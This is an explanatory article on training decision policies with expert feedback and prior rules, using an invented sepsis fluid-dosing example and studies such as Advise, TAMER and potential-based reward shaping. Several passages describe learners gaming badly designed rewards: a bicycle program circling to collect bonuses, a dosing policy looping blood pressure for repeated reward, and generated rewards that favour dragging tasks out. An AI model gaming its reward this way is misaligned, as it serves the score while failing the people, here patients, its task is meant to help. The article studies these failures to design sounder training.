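# Expert feedback during training compared with rules given in advance: upvotes, downvotes, merges and splits

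## What is active expert feedback, and how does it differ from rules given in advance?

Active expert feedback trains a decision-making program by having someone who knows the task judge its output while it is still learning. The expert, such as a doctor or a pilot, does not need to know machine learning. A more traditional method is to write the expert's knowledge down as rules before training begins. Both methods are useful when a program would learn poorly from recorded data alone. Many of these cases are in medicine, because hospitals have large records of past treatment but cannot let a program experiment on patients to fill the gaps.

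### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Its central object is the policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, define a policy as the probability of choosing each action *a* in each state *s*, where the state is the description of the situation that the learner (the learning algorithm) receives. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, with outcomes where someone noted them. The reward is a number that scores each step, and the learner searches for the policy with the highest expected total,

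$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Someone has to choose the reward, which is difficult in medicine. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that death is an important outcome but gives the learner few signals, while rewarding short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early.

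The AI Clinician, a research system for treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), is an example of a learned policy. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, report that the system's developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It sorts each patient into one of 750 states and suggests a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each state is a situation group, in which every patient gets the same suggestion. The borders between groups are therefore part of the policy, just as the doses are, and a badly drawn border can harm patients even if each dose suits the average patient in its group.

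### Noisy and sparse records

Trajectories are noisy when they contain errors or poor decisions. Some errors come from record-keeping. Zhao notes that an "action" in a hospital database may be the doctor's order rather than the drug a nurse gave, and *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) adds annotation mistakes and imperfect management systems to the causes. Researchers can also introduce noise. In a sepsis analysis in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the policy chooses among no fluid, a low amount and a high amount every four hours, and a missing fluid entry counts as "no fluid". This convention is reasonable, but it makes a forgotten entry look the same as a decision to withhold fluid.

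Records are sparse when they hold too few examples of some situations, or of some actions in those situations. (Sparse rewards, meaning feedback from the environment that seldom arrives, are a separate problem, though hospital data often have both.) The learner estimates how well each action would turn out and favours the highest estimate, but an estimate based on one or two cases can easily be far too high. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, links such overestimates to unsafe recommendations. Developers can delete rare actions from the data, but according to the review, some rare actions are valuable treatments.

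### An invented example: fluid doses for 60 patients

In this invented example, a hospital trains a small fluid-dosing policy on 60 patient records. The learner sorts situations into six groups, A to F, and recommends no fluid, a low dose or a high dose for each. The reward is 1 if the patient leaves intensive care alive and 0 otherwise. To keep the counting simple, each record belongs only to the group that fits the patient's condition when the doctor first chose a dose.

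Group C has 5 records and group D has 7. The other 48 are in groups A, B, E and F. Since there are three possible doses, at least one dose in group C was given to no more than one patient, and if a clerk entered one dose wrongly, a fifth of the group's records are wrong. The learner will still recommend a dose for group C, because a policy has to cover every group.

A doctor who reviews this policy during training can send four signals:

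- An **upvote** is the judgement that an action, rule or group on the screen is right, for instance that the low dose suits group A.
- A **downvote** is the judgement that it is wrong, for instance that nobody in group C should get the high dose.
- A **merge** is the judgement that two groups should be one, as when the doctor sees no medical difference between C and D.
- A **split** is the judgement that one group mixes cases that need different treatment, such as patients with healthy hearts and patients with heart failure.

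An expert uses upvotes and downvotes to judge what the policy recommends, and merges and splits to judge how it groups cases. A merge or split doesn't specify which dose is right. If the doctor merges C and D, the new group has 12 records, and the learner still has to work out from them what to recommend.

Merges and splits were used on clusters before they were used on policies. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues describe a project in which machine-learning specialists clustered protein structures and biochemists criticised the result, saying for example that two proteins did or did not belong together. The specialists first adjusted the clustering by hand between meetings, but this was so laborious that they wrote algorithms that took in such constraints directly. The biochemists could then try many clusterings in one sitting. They judged pairs of proteins, whereas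 a merge in the dosing example joins two whole groups and so commits the doctor to much more.

### Before training or during it

A prior rule is knowledge that the expert states before training, without having seen what the model learns. An example is "Never give the high dose to a patient with fluid on the lungs." Najar and Chetouani call this general advice, meaning that it contains everything the learner needs to apply it. They trace the approach to a card-playing program from 1981, whose designers wrote its concepts, rules and heuristics as expressions in the programming language LISP.

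Najar and Chetouani class feedback as contextual advice, whose meaning depends partly on the moment it refers to. A downvote is useless until the learner knows which action it refers to. They also count comments on recordings of the learner's earlier attempts, so the expert does not have to watch live. But the expert must be responding to a particular thing the learner did.

An expert who gives feedback during training can respond to mistakes the model has made, instead of having to predict them when writing rules. The difference is greater for merges and splits. The doctor could not have asked in advance to merge groups C and D, because they did not exist until the learner created them. The closest alternative would be a rule about which features of a patient matter, but the doctor would have to guess which of those features the learner would misuse. However, a rule also applies to situations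 that neither the records nor the doctor's review cover.

A rule given in advance and a piece of feedback can have identical wording. *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026) describes a system for each approach. In KIM, an expert explains a task in plain language, for instance that a car should slow down before a corner. A language model turns the explanation into the structure of a policy, and the system then uses recorded demonstrations to set the numbers, such as how much to slow down. In INTERPRET, people without technical training inspect what the policy has learned and refine it over several rounds with further instructions and demonstrations. They might give the same instruction about corners, but after seeing the car take one too fast, so they would know that the policy needed it.

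### Two meanings of "active"

The word "active" causes confusion because researchers apply it to both the expert and the learner. In active feedback, the expert judges the model's outputs during training, while in active querying, the learner selects what to show the expert. A system can use either without the other.

Classic active learning involves active querying without active feedback. As Amershi and colleagues define it, the learner picks examples from a pool of unlabelled data, often those it is most uncertain about, and requests labels from a person, who may never see anything the model has produced. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) presents RAEL, a system that is harder to classify. After each round of training, RAEL finds the state in which its policy is most uncertain and queries the expert about which actions to prefer there,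 up to a fixed query budget. In a submarine video game, the expert might answer that the player should move up whenever oxygen is low. The learner queries the expert during training, but the expert gives a general rule rather than a judgement of something the model did.

Experts can give active feedback without active querying, either by voting on whatever they choose or by voting on outputs that arrive on a fixed schedule. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared these two arrangements in virtual reality. Their 44 participants sorted crates beside a robot and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for how well it kept its distance. One group opened the voting panel whenever they liked, while the other was prompted after every third crate. Prompted participants voted more often, 9.2 times on average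 against 5.2, and 93 per cent of their votes were positive, against 78 per cent in the unprompted group. But the unprompted votes agreed much better with participants' answers to a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts came just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. The robot also ran on a ready-made navigation program, so the experiment compares ways of collecting votes and does not directly test the policies that such votes would produce. Still, it separates starting an exchange from choosing a question for what the answer might teach the system, two things that "active" tends to blur. The prompting system started every exchange, but it followed a timetable and never chose its questions that way.

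Some systems combine active feedback with active querying, whereas a rule given in advance involves neither. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people vote "right" or "wrong" on the learner's actions, and the learner selects which actions they see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "active" differently, to describe how far the human takes part in producing the behaviour. A person who writes an improved version is active, and one who watches and rates is passive, so a doctor's upvote would count as passive.

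### The four signals among other kinds of human input

Experts can also teach a learner by demonstrating the task, comparing two attempts, correcting one, or writing comments. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and arranges such inputs along nine dimensions. Two matter most here. The first is intent, which is whether the person evaluates behaviour, instructs the learner or describes something about the task. The second is whether the input refers to behaviour the person observed or to a hypothetical case. The table applies both dimensions to the dosing policy.

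| Input | What the doctor does | Intent | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote, downvote | Approves or rejects a recommended dose | Evaluate | One observed output |
| Comparison | Says which of two treatment courses is better | Evaluate | Two observed outputs |
| Correction | Replaces a high dose with a low one | Instruct | An observed output and its replacement |
| Demonstration | Treats a simulated patient | Instruct | Behaviour the doctor supplies |
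| Free text | Writes a comment on the policy | Any of the three | Whatever the comment mentions |
| Prior rule | Forbids a dose for a type of patient | Describe | Hypothetical cases |
| Merge, split | Joins or divides situation groups | No entry in the framework | Observed groups |

Upvotes and downvotes are a form of what Metz and colleagues call critique. They demand less of the expert than demonstrations do, because a doctor can recognize a bad dose without knowing the best one. However, a downvote does not specify the right dose. *CueLearner* (2025) proposes a middle course in which the teacher picks from a short list of ways to improve the action. Free text can express nearly anything, but a program has to interpret it first. Metz and colleagues mention a simple method that reduces a remark to a vote of −1, 0 or +1.

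Metz and colleagues' classification leaves out merges and splits because of how it defines feedback mathematically. In their scheme, a processed piece of feedback links a stretch of behaviour to a number, which the learner uses to update its estimate of the reward. A merge assigns no number to any behaviour. The scheme does let a person declare two things equal, but only in the sense of equally good. Two patients can do equally well on quite different doses and still belong in different groups. A split is closer to an established type, feature selection, because the doctor who asks for one usually has a neglected feature in mind, such as heart failure. Metz and colleagues included only feedback types for which the literature already had working algorithms, so the gap may partly reflect how little researchers have done with grouping judgements in reinforcement learning.

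### Who controls the process

Classifications of this kind describe the message but not who has the final say. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) sort training methods by who has control. The system has control in active learning, and the domain expert has it in machine teaching. Interactive machine learning lies between them, with people and the learner working closely together.

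In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) extend the question from training to use. They argue that many systems labelled "human-in-the-loop" should be called "AI-in-the-loop" instead. A video recommender is human-in-the-loop because people can correct it, but it selects what to show. When a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, a program might flag the diabetes as a reason to reconsider. The physician may agree or may answer that the patient's acute pain comes first. This arrangement is AI-in-the-loop because treatment would go on without the program.

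When the machine makes the decision, developers have to ask how far to trust the human's advice, and they can judge the system largely by its accuracy. A program that advises a human decision-maker has to be transparent to its user and should be judged by whether patients do better. The dosing policy fits both descriptions, because the algorithm controls the updates during training, with the doctor's votes as one input among others, but the doctor can ignore the policy at the bedside.

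*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* is a position paper and does not test any of this. There is some evidence that control at the bedside is a matter of degree. Nagendran and colleagues had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe for patients on a screen, sometimes showing them a suggestion from the AI Clinician. Doctors who saw the suggestion prescribed doses that differed from the unaided ones by an average of 90 millilitres of fluid an hour, although they were free to ignore it. Zhao therefore treats the clinician and the program as a joint policy that researchers must evaluate as a unit, and asks researchers to report whether the recommendations alter the data for future training. The hospital in the dosing example would face that problem as soon as it retrained on patients whose doctors had seen the policy's advice.

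## What do rules given before training do to a policy, and how do they go wrong?

A learning algorithm cannot use a doctor's rule in the form of a sentence, so the designers have to turn it into numbers. They can add it to the reward as a bonus, write it as a preference for some actions over others, or count it as a few extra patient records. The choice matters most when the rule or the data is wrong, because it determines how easily later evidence can override the expert.

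### Bonuses added to the reward

Learning is slow when rewards are rare. In the dosing example, the learner gets one number per patient, at the end, and has to work out which of many doses were responsible. In reward shaping, the expert decides what earns a bonus *F*, which is added to the original reward *R*. The learner trains on *R* + *F*, so it gets feedback before the end.

A bonus that looks sensible can ruin a policy. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

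The same thing could happen with fluid doses. Suppose that a doctor adds a bonus of 1 whenever a patient's blood pressure returns to normal. The discount factor is 0.95, and for a patient whose pressure is now low, a steady recovery is worth 10 in total, including the one bonus it earns. But the policy could also raise the pressure, let it fall and raise it again, collecting the bonus at every second step. Repeated for ever, this would be worth

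$$1 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 10.26$$

The learner therefore favours the loop over recovery. The doctor could hardly have foreseen this, because the result depends on technical settings. If the first bonus came one step later, the loop would be worth 9.74, which is less than 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would be worth 5.3, and with 0.99, about 50.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising the state is. A step from *s* to the next state *s′* then earns

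$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket adds γΦ(*s*₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after *T* steps only γ^*T* Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. If the trajectory never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. If it does end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state, so all policies get the same constant and their ranking doesn't change. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping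 in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

In the dosing example, if Φ is 1 for normal blood pressure and 0 for low, raising the pressure now earns a reward of 0.95. Letting it fall one step later earns a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.95, so each round of the loop earns nothing in total.

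Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma adds that other forms can be safe under extra assumptions, but these are easy to get wrong. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) discusses a way of converting arbitrary bonuses that protects only the first action of a trajectory, so later actions may be worse than without the bonus. The same difficulty arises when language models write the bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to be safe, and warns that bonuses given at every step can favour dragging a task out.

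The guarantee also limits the expert. Because a potential-based bonus cannot change which policy is best, it cannot correct a wrong reward. If the reward favours the high dose for patients with fluid on the lungs, the best policy will still give that dose to them, whatever potential the expert chooses. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that such a bonus has the same effect on the learner's updates as starting the learner with different estimates of each action's value. The expert's bonus therefore acts as an initial estimate that the learner revises with experience.

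How much a first guess helps depends on its quality. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained programs to reach a goal on a small grid by crossing a line of lava with a single gap. The programs could see only the squares near them. The table shows the results of ten runs with each type of bonus.

| Bonus | Average success rate during training | Early episodes ending in lava | Runs that never learned |
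|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 22.5% | 1 |
| Potential based on the shortest safe path | 0.84 | 28.9% | 0 |
| Potential based on straight-line distance | 0.45 | 53.3% | 3 |
| Bonus for getting closer, no charge for moving away | 0.00 | 7.7% | 10 |

The last bonus repeats the bicycle mistake, and it also failed in all ten runs on a grid with a wall instead of lava. The two potentials have the same guarantee, but only the one that accounted for obstacles sped up learning. The other used straight-line distance, which a person without a map would probably choose, and it more than doubled the early deaths. Its potential rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 wherever an episode ended, including in the lava. Halfway across, a step into the lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The bonuses cancel out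 over a whole episode, but a learner early in training responds to single steps. A hospital that used minus a severity score as its potential would create the same problem, because a patient's death also ends the trajectory.

### Preferred and avoided actions

Designers can also apply the rule to the choice of action instead of changing the reward. In *Knowledge-Based Probabilistic Logic Learning* (Odom, Khot and colleagues, 2015), the expert states conditions, a preferred answer and an answer to avoid. In the dosing example, a rule might be: "If the patient has fluid on the lungs, prefer the low dose to the high dose." The expert does not have to quantify how much better the low dose is. The conditions can also include relations between things, such as one car being in front of another.

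The system learns a policy by imitating recorded decisions. It builds the policy from a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the previous ones. For a given record and action, the correction is

$$\Delta = \alpha\,[I - P] + (1 - \alpha)\,[n_{+} - n_{-}]$$

Here *I* is 1 if the record shows that action and 0 if it does not, and *P* is the probability that the policy currently gives the action. The number of rules that prefer the action in this situation is *n*₊, and the number that avoid it is *n*₋. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the data count. (The paper's formula uses α in this way, but its algorithm swaps the two weights.)

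Suppose a record shows that a doctor gave the high dose to a patient with fluid on the lungs, the policy gives that dose a probability of 0.8, and α is 0.5. The record pushes the probability up by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while the rule pushes it down by 0.5. The next tree therefore makes the high dose less likely, even though the doctor gave it.

Odom and colleagues tested advice given before training on a simulated five-lane motorway. The system learned from 100 trajectories by a driver who made poor choices in certain situations, such as always keeping to the left lane. The advice was to stay in the current lane unless there were cars ahead. The researchers measured how often the learned policy agreed with a driver who drove correctly. Without advice, it agreed 52.5 per cent of the time. When they used the advice only as the starting model, it agreed 52.2 per cent of the time, because later trees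 fitted the bad driving and undid the advice. When they applied the advice at every step, agreement rose to 96.0 per cent.

Training on bad data does not always undo the benefit of a good starting model, however. In a second test, labelling microscope images of a fruit fly's nerve cord, using the advice as a starting model raised accuracy from 69.3 to 91.6 per cent. Applying the advice throughout raised accuracy to 99.1 per cent. The researchers had added errors to the labels of one type of region and then wrote advice about the affected regions, so the experiment shows how well the method uses advice that addresses the right problem. It provides little evidence about whether an expert would find that problem.

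Rules persist despite contrary data, which helps when the data is bad but also stops good data from correcting a bad rule. With α at 0.5, the formula gives −*P*/2 for any record of an action that one rule avoids. This is negative until the probability reaches zero, so training eventually follows the rule over the data. More records do not help, because the rule applies to each new record too. The designers could give the data more weight, but they would have to suspect the rule first. Odom and colleagues found that weights between 0.25 and 0.75 all worked reasonably well with good advice, and left the effect of noisy advice to future work.

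### Rules that count as data

With pseudo-observations, the designers treat a rule as if it were a number of imaginary records. Statisticians use this method in clinical trials to combine existing opinion with new results. A standard way to express an opinion about a success rate is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which acts like *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures. After *s* successes among *n* real patients, the estimated success rate is

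$$\frac{a + s}{a + b + n}$$

The review *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* calls *a* + *b* the effective sample size, meaning the number of observations the opinion is worth. The simulations in *A Bayesian Treatment Selection Design for Phase II Randomised Cancer Clinical Trials* include opinions worth 10 to 50 patients per group.

Reinforcement learning can use the same device, with or without an expert. The algorithm in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) adds imaginary visits to its count for every action in every state. These visits all lead to an invented state with a very high reward, which encourages the learner to try actions it has little data on. The imaginary visits have less effect as real ones accumulate.

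A wrong rule should therefore fade as evidence comes in, but sparse data can make this very slow. Suppose a doctor believes that the low dose works for patients with a rare heart condition, and the designers enter this as 10 imaginary successes. In fact the low dose always fails, while giving no fluid works half the time. After *n* real failures, the learner estimates the low dose's success rate as 10/(10 + *n*), which falls below one half only when *n* is more than 10. If 1 record in 50 comes from a patient with this condition who received the low dose, the hospital will need more than 500 records on average before the policy changes. With 60 records it would have about one such patient, and the estimate would still be 91 per cent.

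Real evidence is rarely so one-sided. If one in five of these patients did well on the low dose anyway, it would take 17 of them, or about 850 records, to outweigh the rule. If the hospital counted the rule as only 2 observations, 4 patients, or about 200 records, would be enough, but three mistaken entries could then overturn a correct rule. Doctors have most reason to write rules for rare situations, where there are the fewest records to correct them. Prohibitions are even harder to correct if the learner gathers its own data, because a policy that never takes an action produces no evidence about it.

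Choosing the number of imaginary patients is partly a matter of judgement. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* collected clinicians' opinions about treatments for a complication of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. For one drug, the clinicians' combined opinion was worth about 5 patients or about 22, depending on how variable the researchers assumed the trial results would be. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, which deals with very rare diseases, recommends showing experts how many observations their opinion is worth. Doctors may want to qualify a casual opinion if they learn that it will count for more than the results from the next ten patients.

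### What rules can do that data cannot

Despite these risks, rules have advantages over recorded data and feedback. They can guide the policy from the start of training, when an expert has nothing to judge yet. A hospital committee can also read a rule, argue about it and trace a recommendation back to it. A downvote is harder to audit, because its effect depends on how the learner generalises from one case to others.

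Rules can also cover situations that are rare in the data. Skilled people avoid dangerous situations, so their trajectories contain few examples of how to get out of one. Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, tested this by leaving certain states out of the demonstrations and giving advice about what to do there. The advised learner did much better than two learners that had to choose randomly in those states.

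The main purpose of their study was to learn from demonstrators who make mistakes. It used inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner watches someone perform a task, infers the reward that would explain their behaviour, and then works out a policy for that reward. The standard method assumes that the demonstrator nearly always acts in the best way. Kunapuli and colleagues dropped this assumption and let an expert name preferred and avoided actions or states. The learner then looks for a reward under which

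$$\text{value of preferred} - \text{value of avoided} \geq \zeta + \delta$$

The learner makes the gap ζ as large as it can, and the expert can raise δ to make a piece of advice harder to violate. Separate weights set how much the demonstrations and the advice count, so the learner can compromise where they conflict.

In the most extreme test, the demonstrator moved at random on a 10 × 10 grid. Random moves give no information about what the demonstrator wants, so without advice the learner inferred a reward of zero everywhere and moved at random too. The researchers then added nine pieces of advice, each recommending a diagonal step from one of the squares on the diagonal before the goal. With this advice the learner recovered a reasonable reward, although the advice covered less than a tenth of the grid.

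Kunapuli and colleagues also found that advice improved learners' performance on four other tasks: crossing a grid with pits, controlling traffic lights, sailing and driving. On the grid with pits, the learner without advice never reached the goal more than half the time, while the advised learners came close to optimal behaviour. The experts' workload looks small, at 8 to 45 action preferences per task. Preferences between states took only two or three statements and gave better results on three of the four tasks, though a single statement could cover many states.

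These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Kunapuli and colleagues wrote the advice themselves for simulations they understood completely. On the grid with pits, the state advice was that the goal is the best square and the pits are the worst, which comes close to stating the reward that the learner was supposed to infer. The evidence on noise is also incomplete. The researchers made demonstrators act at random 15 or 30 per cent of the time and found that learners without advice did poorly, but they did not run advised learners on the same demonstrations. They tested flawed advice only with perfect demonstrations. When they left out 10 per cent of the states named in the advice, the learner could recover some of the missing information from the demonstrations, but wrong entries did more damage than missing ones.

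Rules can also help a policy cope with new surroundings. *Learning to Drive Using Sparse Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combined a learned policy with a simple rule-based driver in a driving simulator. On a route not used in training, the combination completed the whole course, while other reinforcement-learning systems completed less than 10 per cent. It also earned about 5 per cent more reward than the rule-based driver alone. But the weight of the rules mattered here too, because a policy that had to stay very close to them could not improve on them, while one with too much freedom wasted its training on random exploration.

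### Knowing which rules to write

All these methods assume that the expert can work out in advance which advice the learner needs. Odom, Kumaraswamy and colleagues criticize the 2015 method for this assumption in *Learning through Advice-Seeking via Transfer* (2016), though two of them had helped develop it. An expert can correct systematic errors in the data only by knowing where they are, and experts who rarely look at old records may not know. A doctor may understand fluid on the lungs well without knowing that night staff often leave the fluid entry blank.

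Golivand and colleagues built RAEL to ask for advice during training because they consider dense advice given up front expensive and often infeasible. Experts must also write the conditions for their rules in terms that the learner can recognise, and these terms can be coarse. In the video game Kangaroo, for example, "left of the ladder" describes many different screens.

The 2016 paper addresses this problem by giving the expert a draft rule. Its system, LAST, translates a rule from another subject. For example, a rule that students write papers with their advisers might become a rule that actors work under other people in the same film. The translation produces far too many candidates, so LAST keeps the ones that best fit the training data. The expert can then edit the rule's conditions, and decides which answer it should favour. The draft about actors would wrongly imply that they work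 under their fellow actors, which the expert could fix by adding that the second person must be a director. The system then applies the finished rule throughout training, as in the 2015 method.

The researchers tested LAST on five data sets, two about universities and one each about films, academic citations and sports teams, after adding random errors at a rate of 20 per cent. The expert could change only one rule for each model. LAST did at least as well as systems that used translated rules without an expert, and significantly better on most of the data sets, but the expert's edits to the conditions improved the results on only three of the five. The researchers did not measure how much time the drafts saved.

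The test also only partly answers the original objection, which was about systematic errors, because the errors in the test were random. LAST selects its drafts by how well they fit the faulty data, so a systematic error could rank a wrong draft first and keep the right one off the list. The tasks involved predicting relationships, such as who worked under whom, and the researchers left sequences of decisions for later work. The expert does respond to something a machine has produced, but it is a rule borrowed from another subject and doesn't show the expert what the policy itself has learned.

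## How does a learner use an upvote or a downvote?

A vote refers to something the policy has produced, but it gives the learner far less information than a rule. When the doctor in the dosing example upvotes the low dose for group A, the learner receives only a group, a dose and a plus sign. How the learner should change the policy depends on what the doctor meant by the plus sign, and researchers have built algorithms on three different interpretations.

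### Three readings of a vote

The simplest method is to treat a vote as a reward. The designers add 1 to the reward for an upvote, subtract 1 for a downvote and run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the total. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 system of this kind, in which a trainer gave rewards of +0.5 or −0.5 and silence counted as 0. The system learned useful policies when the trainer was consistent and worse ones otherwise.

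On the second reading, a vote is evidence about which action is right. The doctor knows the right dose for group A, and each vote is a slightly unreliable report of it. The learner uses the votes to infer what the doctor believes and does not try to collect them for their own sake.

On the third view, an upvote means that the action was better than what the learner currently tends to do, and a downvote means that it was worse.

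The readings give different results when an expert stops praising a habit that the learner already has. Suppose the doctor upvotes the low dose for the first 10 patients in group A, is satisfied, and says nothing more about it. If votes are rewards and silence counts as 0, the low dose's average score falls from 1 after 10 patients to 0.48 after 21. If the high dose earned one upvote in two trials, its average is 0.5, so the learner switches to it. This calculation leaves out the original reward, which might prevent the switch. If votes are evidence, silence adds none, and the 10 upvotes still favour the low dose. If votes are comments on current behaviour, the learner should expect silence, because a dose that it always recommends is no better than its usual behaviour. On both of these readings, the learner keeps recommending the low dose.

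TAMER, an algorithm that Knox and Stone introduced in the late 2000s, falls between the first two readings. It learns to predict the score a person would give each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future scores, on the assumption that the person has already considered the consequences. This removes the incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect praise, but a small reward can still discourage the action it was meant to encourage. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier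 burst, so the predicted score for staying fell.

### Policy shaping: votes as evidence

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, worked out how a learner should combine votes if they are evidence. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each vote is correct with probability *C*, the expert's consistency. Suppose an action has received *u* upvotes and *d* downvotes. If the action is right, the probability of those votes is proportional to *C*^*u* (1 − *C*)^*d*. If it is wrong, *C* and 1 − *C* change places. When the learner starts with no opinion either way, Bayes' rule gives

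$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{D}}{C^{D} + (1 - C)^{D}}, \qquad D = u - d$$

Only the net number of votes *D* matters, so three upvotes and a downvote count the same as two upvotes. With *C* = 0.8 and *D* = 2, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With one net upvote it is 0.8, and with one net downvote it is 0.2. If *C* is 0.5, the votes are random and the probability is always 0.5.

The learner also has its own estimates from the patient records. Suppose that for group A it currently gives no fluid a probability of 0.2, the low dose 0.3 and the high dose 0.5. The doctor has cast two net upvotes for the low dose and none for the others. The learner multiplies its own probabilities by those from the votes and rescales the results to add up to 1:

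| Dose | Learner's own probability | Probability right, from votes | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.16 |
| Low | 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.282 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.40 |

The low dose is now narrowly the favourite. Zhang and colleagues present the method in this form, which oddly limits the effect of upvotes but not of downvotes. A dose without votes has a factor of 0.5 and no factor can exceed 1, so even a hundred upvotes could at most double the low dose's standing against the others.

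Griffith and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the expert has exactly one right action in mind for each state. An upvote for the low dose then also counts against the other two options. The factors become *C*² = 0.64 for the low dose and (1 − *C*)² = 0.04 for each of the others, and the final probabilities are 0.04 for no fluid, 0.87 for the low dose and 0.09 for the high dose. The same two votes have a much larger effect, but the result is reliable only if the assumption holds, and two doses may suit a patient equally well. One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published it, thought the assumption too strong.

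The researchers tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. They compared it with three methods that convert votes into numerical rewards, including the traditional method, which adds them to the game's own reward. The table shows how much Advise and the traditional method each gained over a learner without votes in the first 300 games, as a fraction of the highest possible total.

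| Simulated teacher | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, votes as reward | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, votes as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on every action, always right | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Votes on every action, right 55% of the time | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Votes on half of actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Votes on a tenth of actions, always right | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

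Advise never did much worse than the learner without votes, but infrequent votes badly hurt the reward method in Pac-Man. In Frogger, the researchers had to keep the reward for each vote very small, because larger rewards sent the frog into endless loops. Advise kept its advantage on a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, where the other methods hardly helped. Those methods require a designer to choose how fast the influence of votes fades, and the setting that suited the small board was wrong for the large one.

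The comparison favoured Advise in two ways. The learner knew the true value of *C*, which a hospital would have to estimate. The researchers also penalised surplus correct moves so that each state had only one right action, which is Advise's central assumption. Real teachers may not fit it, but Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) found in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that votes from 26 people produced better Pac-Man players than votes from a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy. They suggest this was because the people did not discourage other ways of winning.

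### COACH: votes as comments on current behaviour

Policy shaping assumes that the expert's opinion of an action stays the same while the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and the workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. They first learned that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a long detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. In the third round, every dog took the long detour.

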